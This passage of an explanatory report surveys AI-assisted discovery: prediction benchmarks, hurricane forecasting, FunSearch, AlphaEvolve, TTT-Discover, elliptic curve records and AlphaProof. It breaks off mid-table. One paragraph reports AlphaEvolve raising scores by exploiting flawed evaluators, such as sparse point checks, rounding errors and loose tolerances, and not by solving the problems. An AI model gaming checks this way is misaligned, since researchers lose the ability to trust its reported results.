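The models didn't write an answer or reason about the choice. The team measured how surprising each model found the two versions, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Here p_θ is the probability that the model gives to each piece of the text after reading everything before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Counting only the human answers with the highest self-rated expertise raised the experts' score to 66.2%.

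A model could get such a score by having seen the abstracts in training. Luo and colleagues compared each passage's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since a text that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorized. Unlike the Gettysburg Address, the BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern. The models also did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts before training ended. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test articles left out, still beat the experts.

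The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, so they must have been using information about the study, not just traces the edits left in the wording. They may not use that information in a way that resembles human thinking. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backward also excelled at BrainBench.

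Choosing between two results is much easier than proposing one, because the test's designers have already reduced the possibilities to two and the model only has to rank them. Similarly, AlphaFold without an alignment could recognize good structures that it couldn't find. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a binary choice and suggest that future models could generate the possible results themselves.

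*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used harder formats. Its 405 questions covered experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, and others required a description of the outcome or a number. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Accuracy generally fell from multiple choice to descriptions to numbers, as we would expect if the objection to BrainBench is right, although part of the fall is because guessing works better on multiple choice. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

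The models' stated confidence also didn't track their accuracy. Experts were correct about 5% of the time when they thought a result was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the confidence they reported. In BrainBench, by contrast, accuracy was higher when the gap in perplexity was larger. This may be because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it in words.

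AI research is convenient for such tests because experiments are quick to run and their results are usually numbers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two research ideas to a model and had it pick the one that worked better. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, which is about chance. After further training on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, and with a program that fetched related papers, it reached 77% on 1,585 newer pairs. When it was instead trained to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was about 48%, slightly below where it started, perhaps because it learned from reasoning it had produced when it was barely better than chance. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right, only seven more than the 22 that five experts got by majority vote.

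Newer models have some of this ability without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how much a proposed change would raise or lower a program's score on a machine-learning task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, got the direction right for 82% of the 269 changes analyzed, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. For Opus 5.5, R² ranged from 0.94 on spotting toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

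These models wrote a chain of thought, so their predictions aren't pure intuition. But Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.35 even at the lowest reasoning setting, which suggests that most of the ability doesn't depend on long deliberation. Bansal and colleagues estimate that running only the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the improvement available from the best idea. The ranking can therefore help researchers decide which ideas to run, but it doesn't replace running them.

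In social science, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) prompted GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would in 70 survey experiments. The effects calculated from these simulated answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) asked models to forecast the size of each effect from the researchers' published plans. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations on 862 results from 21 papers released since May 2026, after its training data ended. Most of the effects were also small, so it is more informative to compare the model's error with that of simpler predictions. Its mean squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the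 other papers.

### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is probably the clearest case of a trained network beating both experts and conventional programs at a practical task. Conventional models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, while a network learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next.

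Google DeepMind's hurricane model, described in a *Nature* paper announced on August 6, 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company equates this to roughly ten years of progress in meteorology. The 2026 season has been a good test because no model could have trained on it. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How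 AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), and the storm came ashore there.

Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns that AI hurricane models differ a lot in quality, so credit for accurate forecasts belongs to particular systems more than to the method.

The newest experimental version of DeepMind's model produces 64 forecasts at a time. Forecasters use the whole set, and its spread shows how uncertain the future is. This isn't a search, because no step scores the forecasts and keeps the best one.

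### A hint for knot theorists

A network's predictions can also help when they aren't the answer researchers want. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., 2021) studied knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with invariants, quantities that stay the same if the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and nobody knew of a close connection between the two kinds.

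The team trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network did far better than chance, so there had to be some connection. They then measured which inputs affected the prediction most, and three stood out. The mathematicians did the rest of the search themselves. They combined the three inputs into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. Their first version of the conjecture was false, but they found counterexamples, changed the error term and proved the new version.

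### What the successful cases share

All these systems give answers in a fixed format, such as a formula in a known set of symbols, a choice between two abstracts or a map of the atmosphere. The *SciPredict* results suggest that looser formats are harder, but a fixed format doesn't guarantee success. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examined models that predict people's behavior from descriptions of an experimental task. Under new experimental conditions, the models' predictions could be wildly wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship, and the standard checks had missed the problem.

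The evidence is stronger that one-pass prediction needs many solved cases, because several teams improved predictions by adding cases. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. After this training, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before on studies outside its training data. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that records of past experiments can improve a model's ranking of new ones more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort.

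The kind of training example matters as much as the number. Alfarano and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on a million backward-built systems, and it solved only 2.3% of the random systems with two or three equations. When 0.1% of the million examples were systems that software had solved forward, for a slightly easier problem, it solved 9.2%.

Meteorologists disagree about how closely a new case must resemble the training cases for a network to predict it. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weather network couldn't forecast Category 5 storms after researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones from its training data. Other studies found that AI models underpredict record-breaking weather, and some researchers concluded that such models can't extrapolate beyond their training data.

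*Beyond the record* (2026) objects that those studies of records tested models that give a single forecast. When the weather could develop in several ways, a best guess tends to lie near the average, so it will fall short whenever an extreme outcome occurs, even if the network has learned extremes well. A fairer test is whether a model that gives probabilities assigned a reasonable one to the record-breaking event. Networks do well on that test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that they beat the leading European physics-based ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time considered. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports that the advantage of two AI models already in operational use was larger near the cyclones than over the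 globe as a whole.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A temperature that breaks the record in one place is often normal in another, so the network has probably been trained on similar weather from somewhere else. Deleting every very strong cyclone from the training data leaves the network with nothing similar to learn from. If this is right, prediction extends much more easily to new combinations of familiar things than to a kind of event that is missing from the data.

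A prediction's usefulness also depends on how easy it is to check. The Lyapunov network fails on about nine in ten random systems, but the checker identifies the failures within seconds or minutes, so the remaining answers are reliable. A model that correctly predicts a quarter of new laboratory results has a higher success rate but is much less useful, because finding out which predictions are correct requires doing the experiments.

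## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for new constructions?

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, relies on a fast checker even more than the Lyapunov network does. In the experiments described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023), its language model wrote on the order of a million programs. Most were useless, but a few improved on mathematicians' best results.

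### One round of FunSearch

A person first supplies two pieces of ordinary code. One is the evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns a score. The other is a skeleton that handles the routine part of the problem and calls one function, which starts out trivial. FunSearch only changes that function. Each round has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favoring high scores and, among versions that score the same, short code.
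2. It pastes them into a prompt in order of score, labeled version 0 and version 1, and the language model writes version 2.
3. The evaluator runs the new version. If it crashes or takes too long, FunSearch throws it away.
4. Otherwise the new version goes into the database with its score, and a later prompt may include it.

FunSearch divides its database into ten separate populations, called islands, and takes both programs in a prompt from the same island. Without this separation, variants of one early success could soon fill the whole database. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five worst islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

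FunSearch never changes the model's weights. Everything it learns about the problem is in the database, and each prompt includes only two programs from it.

### Cap sets

The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate. The addition is modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. Geometrically, no three of the points lie on a line, even if the line wraps around the edges of the grid. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

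The largest possible cap set has 4 points in two dimensions and 9, 20, 45 and 112 points in dimensions three to six. The maximum is unknown in higher dimensions. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is too many to try. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

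*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which reimplements FunSearch, describes how the system's skeleton builds a cap set greedily. The model writes a priority function that gives every point a number. The skeleton then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple.

In two dimensions, suppose the priority function gives every point the same number, so the skeleton tries them in the order 00, 01, 02, 10 and so on. It adds 00 and 01 but skips 02, because 00 + 01 + 02 = 03, which is 00 modulo 3. It then adds 10 and 11 and skips the remaining points, because each would complete a triple. The result has four points, the best possible. In eight dimensions, the same order produces only the 2⁸ = 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, so the improvement from 256 to 512 has to come from a better order.

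Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 runs found a priority function that gives 512. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that the model did not produce the winning program immediately, and classifies the method as search by enumeration.

### Why search over programs?

FunSearch has the model write a priority function rather than list the points of a cap set. The skeleton enforces the rule against forbidden triples whatever the function is, so every program that runs produces a valid cap set, and the search only has to make it larger. If the model listed the points instead, a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions would be a list of 4,096 coordinates, and changing one of them would often create a forbidden triple.

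Searching over programs also favors structured objects. A few lines of code can describe a huge set if the set follows a pattern, and large cap sets tend to follow one. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so their changes to a program are more likely to be sensible than their changes to a list of numbers. But the search will probably miss an object with no short description, however good it is.

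People can also read a program, and this led to FunSearch's other cap set result. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as n increases, which they express as the capacity

$$C = \sup_n \, c_n^{1/n},$$

where c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. To prove that C is large, they build enormous cap sets out of smaller objects called admissible sets. FunSearch searched for those too. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, the researchers studied the programs it found, noticed symmetries in the solutions, and restricted the search to admissible sets with the same symmetries. The smaller search space soon yielded much larger sets. They raised the known lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. *X-evolve* later reached 2.2203 with another program search. The best upper bound is 2.756, so both results leave most of the gap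 open.

*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* reports that the FunSearch team found these admissible sets with a language model but failed to find them with a SAT solver (a general-purpose program for logical constraints) or with genetic algorithms that make random changes. The model's training data appear to have had nothing specifically to do with cap sets, so it probably hadn't learned how to do this from them. A repeat of the experiment today would be harder to interpret because, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* warns, any newer model may have seen the record-breaking program in training.

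### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a successor, AlphaEvolve, which uses the same loop but scales up almost every part of it. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of hundreds of lines in any programming language. An evaluation can run for hours on many processors, and the prompt can include background material and detailed results from earlier attempts. AlphaEvolve also uses much stronger models. *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, and that it benefits from better models, while FunSearch did not.

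AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. When applied repeatedly to blocks of very large n × n matrices, the 49-multiplication method takes about n^2.807 steps and the new one takes about n^2.792.

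A method of this kind has the form

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w_{r,ij} \Big(\sum_{k,l} u_{r,kl}\, A_{kl}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k,l} v_{r,kl}\, B_{kl}\Big).$$

Each of the 48 terms multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of A by a weighted sum of the entries of B. Finding a method means finding 2,304 weights u, v and w that make the formula correct for all matrices. Anyone can check a proposed set of weights by expanding the formula.

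AlphaEvolve found those weights by evolving a program that searches for them by gradient descent. Its designers supplied a standard version of the program as a starting point. The language model searches over numerical optimizers, and each optimizer searches over weights. A call to a large model takes much more computation than a step of gradient descent, and this arrangement lets each call start many such steps.

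### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then tried AlphaEvolve on a wide range of mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the area might have obtained any one of the results with a few months of work. He also said that encouragement such as "You can do this" in the prompt seemed to help, and that nobody knew why.

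AlphaEvolve did well where good constructions have algebraic structure, but it struggled with a problem about approximating the distribution of prime numbers, even with hints from experts. The team also used it to look for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none, although that may only mean the conjectures are true.

Sometimes AlphaEvolve raised the score without solving the problem. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a finite number of points, the search can find a function that is negative between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited rounding errors and overly generous tolerances. Any strong optimizer will find these loopholes, so the reliability of a search is limited by its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues had to rewrite the flawed evaluators, for example to use exact arithmetic or to score doubtful cases conservatively.

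People still have to write a good evaluator, state the problem, and supply a first program, usually a naive one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They discovered many of the requirements only after seeing the results of the first experiments.

### How much does the evolution matter?

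Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time. One version had no evolution, so the model always started from the same initial program. Others left the background material out of the prompt or used only a small language model. The researchers ran these versions on the matrix problem and on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every removal made the results noticeably worse.

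Those tests show that AlphaEvolve does better with evolution than without it, but not whether a much simpler method would do as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The simplest method asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, also shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of how well they scored. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same Gemini 2.5 family.

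Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are four of the results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
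| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve isn't a fair comparison, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. But its lead on the kissing number is too large to ignore, and evolution ought to help on that problem. Gideoni and colleagues note that a model's first answer usually tries to list the vectors directly instead of extending known constructions. A record therefore needs many small improvements, each building on the last. The kissing number was also one of the two problems on which Novikov and colleagues tested removing evolution, which may partly explain why their results look more favorable to evolution.

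The prompt and the problem formulation mattered more than the search procedure. With ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, the system reached its best published result in three out of three runs. With a plain prompt, it did so in one of three. AlphaEvolve's search had improved the bound for the uncertainty inequality only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers themselves reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods improved the bound to 0.3482.

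The comparison has some weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the runs are expensive, and a different evolutionary system might have done better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source program on six of nine problems under matched conditions, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The details of the evolutionary method therefore make some difference, although these comparisons did not include plain repeated sampling.

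These results suggest that a good model needs less guidance from the program around it. A weak model with a million tries depends heavily on the database to accumulate progress, while a strong one can often write a good optimizer from scratch. This isn't evidence that intuition alone is enough, because independent sampling is still a search, even though no attempt builds on another. Many of the sampled programs also run their own numerical searches.

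### Training the model during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not change the model's weights during the search, so every attempt comes from the same network. TTT-Discover, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), trains the network on the open question during the search. The model proposes a batch of solutions, the evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights before the next batch.

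Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. For an open question this is the wrong goal, because one excellent answer is worth more than any number of decent ones. In simplified form, TTT-Discover maximizes

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\Big[e^{\beta \,\text{score}(x,y)}\Big].$$

When β is close to zero, this objective is the average score, and as β grows, it approaches the best score the model can produce. Suppose one model always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.5 on 99 tries out of 100 and 1.0 on the remaining try. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.505. With β = 20, the objective is still 0.6 for the first model but 0.77 for the second, so training would favor the second.

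TTT-Discover chooses which earlier solutions to build on using a rule adapted from AlphaZero's tree search. The rule favors solutions that have led to high scores but gives some weight to those rarely tried. With the same model and amount of computing, TTT-Discover did significantly better than ThetaEvolve, which also trains during the search but relies on more conventional evolution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* attributes the difference to TTT-Discover's objective and reuse rule.

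This method is hard to classify as either search or learned intuition. It uses the training procedure of amortized prediction, but on a single question, so there are no later questions on which to reuse the training. The network learns its intuition for the problem from the results of its own search.

It may be better to store what the search learns in a memory than in the model's weights. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the training in TTT-Discover with an evolving memory and kept the rest of the framework. Their version did better on all five mathematical tasks they tried, with 83% to 85% less computation. Their model had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so a larger one might give a different result.

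### Elliptic curves of high rank

Elliptic curves show how a search can depend on theory that people worked out in advance. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists study its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two rational points normally meets the curve at a third, and reflecting the third across the horizontal axis gives another rational point. Repeating this can produce infinitely many rational points from a few starting points. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

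Elliptic curves of high rank are hard to find but easy to confirm. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, a challenge for AI systems, requires only the equation and the x-coordinates of 30 points, and a program checks that the points lie on the curve and are independent. This proves that the rank is at least 30. To show that it is exactly 30, mathematicians have to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

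Random curves almost never have high rank. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a better place to look, a family of curves that depends on a single number t. He published its equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in all, in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026). The family comes with formulas for 17 independent points, so a typical curve in it has rank at least 17. A computer can then run through values of t, use a quick test to pick out promising curves, and search those for additional points. At t = −9529/5471, Elkies found 11 points beyond the 17 given by the formulas, setting a record of 28. In 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun searched the same family and found a curve with 12 additional points, raising the record to 29 (Simons Collaboration, *Record breaking elliptic curve!*, 2024).

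The next records came much faster. Epoch AI dates a curve of rank at least 30 to August 20, 2026, and one of rank at least 31 to August 23. It credits both to Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, although both know the field well. By October 17, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on the social network Mathstodon.

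The order of discovery is slightly less clear than the order of publication. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) lists a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun dated 2025. Elkies calls the August curve the first *published* one of rank 30, so there may have been an earlier, unpublished curve.

It is also unclear how much of the August advance came from a new idea. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) attributes the year's records to AI-assisted searches using the technique Elkies pioneered. But Elkies checked the rank-30 and rank-31 curves and found that neither belongs to the 2006 family. Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method by August 25, when Elkies wrote about the curves. Both accounts could be right if Claude helped find a different family and then searched it in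 the same way. In that case, the most valuable step would have been choosing where to search, which was also Elkies's contribution in 2006.

AI also helped recover the original family. Elkies had described it in 2007 without giving the equation, and expected it to be difficult to reconstruct. Nobody is known to have done so until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein sent Elkies an equation he had worked out with Claude and xAI's Grok. Rubinstein had also located the 2006 record curve in the family.

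## How does AlphaProof find proofs, and how much does its search contribute?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve get a score for every candidate, so they can build on a construction that is only slightly better than the last. A partial proof has no such score, so AlphaProof learns to estimate how much of the proof remains. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works and how its results change with more search.

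### Proof steps as moves

A proof in Lean goes through a series of states. Each state lists the goals, which are statements that still need a proof, and the hypotheses, which are facts available for proving them. Each step is a tactic, a short command that changes the state. Suppose the goal is "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". One tactic turns P and Q into hypotheses and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. Another splits this goal into two, Q and P. Each of these matches a hypothesis and takes one more tactic to prove. The proof is complete when no goals remain. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error. At the end, Lean's kernel, the part of the program that guarantees correctness, checks the whole proof.

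Some tactics make a single logical step, while others run a small search of their own. One of the sample proofs that Hubert and colleagues published is for a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. It takes four positive numbers, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, that add up to 1, and the task is to show that

$$a^a\, b^b\, c^c\, d^d < \frac{1}{a + 2b + 3c + 4d}.$$

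AlphaProof's solution has two main tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between weighted means, which shows that a^a b^b c^c d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second gives hints, such as the cube of a − b, to `nlinarith`, a conventional program that tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones. The learned part of AlphaProof chose the weighted-means inequality and the hints, and `nlinarith` did the algebra.

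### The tree

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It reads a state as text and produces two outputs: suggested tactics, and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. The search builds a tree with the theorem at the root, a branch for each tactic, and a new state at the end of each branch. It repeats three steps:

1. Starting at the root, follow the most promising tactics until they reach a state that the search hasn't expanded yet.
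2. Sample six tactics from the network and run them in Lean. Discard any that fail, and merge those that lead to the same state.
3. Estimate the number of tactics remaining from the new state, and use this number to update the estimates along the path back to the root.

In state s, the most promising tactic a is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \gamma^{\,T(s,a)-1}.$$

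T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof. With γ at 0.99, Q is 1 when one tactic remains and about 0.90 when eleven remain. N is the number of times the search has tried each tactic, so the other term is a bonus for tactics it has rarely tried. The factor c(s) sets the size of the bonus and grows slowly with the number of visits.

The policy π also affects the bonus, but only slightly. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, so a tactic that the network rates 500 times as likely as another gets a bonus only about 3% larger. The policy mostly matters earlier, when it determines which tactics enter the tree. If the search keeps returning to a state, it samples more tactics there, so less likely ones can also enter the tree.

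AlphaProof needs only one successful tactic to prove a goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove all of them. It usually works on the one that looks hardest, since proving the others is useless if that one fails. It measures the distance to a complete proof by the number of tactics in the longest remaining branch rather than the total number of tactics, which rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

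AlphaProof is modeled on the chess program AlphaZero, which must commit to each move and continue from the opponent's reply. AlphaProof has no opponent and keeps a single search tree, so it can return to any state in the tree until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

### Training on 80 million problems

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 tactics from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library.

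Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million Lean versions. Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative IMO problems, the system translated correctly 60% of the time. Mistranslated problems could still be used for training, because each is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

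AlphaProof worked through these problems, trying to prove a statement about half the time and to disprove it the other half. When it succeeded, the policy learned the tactics in the finished proof, and the other output learned how many steps remained at each point. The network did not train on failed attempts. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips), and the translation used another 100,000.

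Training made the search much more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search per problem, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more rounds. Like the chess networks, AlphaProof's network learned from many earlier searches.

### Training on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further after seeing the problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, analogies and possible intermediate results, and another program systematically alters the hypotheses and goals. The best variants are used to generate more, eventually producing hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on both the variants and the original problem.

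Failed proofs all get the same score, but easier variants of a problem give AlphaProof some successes to learn from, and what it learns may carry over to the original. TTT-Discover, which trains on a single open question, doesn't need variants because its attempts get different scores even when none sets a record.

### The 2024 olympiad

IMO contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and DeepMind's systems then worked on them for much longer than the contest allows. Hubert and colleagues report the times for AlphaProof, and Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the time for the geometry problem.

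| Problem | Subject | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |

The total was 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaProof found all three of its solutions through test-time reinforcement learning.

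The system also searched over answers. Some problems ask for an unknown, as in "find all functions with this property", and a Lean proof can't begin without a specific answer to prove. Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each such problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

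### What more search buys

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry and 189 from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. These are the shares it solved, with the average computation per problem:

| Method | Computation | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
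| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, raised the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points. The rate at two minutes was already more than 70% of the rate at 12 hours, which suggests that the network usually finds a proof early or not at all. But even a two-minute run probably includes several hundred rounds of search, so the table doesn't show how well AlphaProof would do without search.

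The contribution of training on variants is harder to judge because it also used far more computation. Fifty TPU-days is 100 times as much as 12 TPU-hours, and 500 is 1,000 times as much. If plain search had kept gaining at the same rate with every doubling, it would have added about 12 points on the IMO problems and 13 or 14 on the Putnam by 500 TPU-days. Training on variants added 15 and 17 points. Its real advantage is probably larger, since tree search usually runs into diminishing returns, but the results for plain search stop at 12 TPU-hours.

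The benefit of search varied greatly by subject. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours raised the success rate on IMO number theory from 38.6% to 61.3%. In combinatorics it rose only from 11.2% to 13.5%, and 500 TPU-days of training on variants brought it to just 20.3%. Poor training data may be one reason, because search can't find a proof if the network never generates a tactic that the proof needs. In the test of 50 problems, Gemini correctly translated only a third of those in combinatorics, compared with 81% in algebra, so AlphaProof probably had less useful training data in combinatorics.

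### Where the ideas come from in geometry

In the original AlphaGeometry, learned suggestions are easier to separate from the rest of the system. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, combined a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that deduces facts by applying geometric and algebraic rules. Many problems need a point that isn't in the original diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, which divides the triangle into matching halves. There are infinitely many points to add, and the engine has no way to choose one. When it can deduce nothing more and the problem is still unsolved, the language model suggests a point and the engine runs again.

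The team tested several versions on 30 IMO geometry problems:

| Source of extra points | Problems solved |
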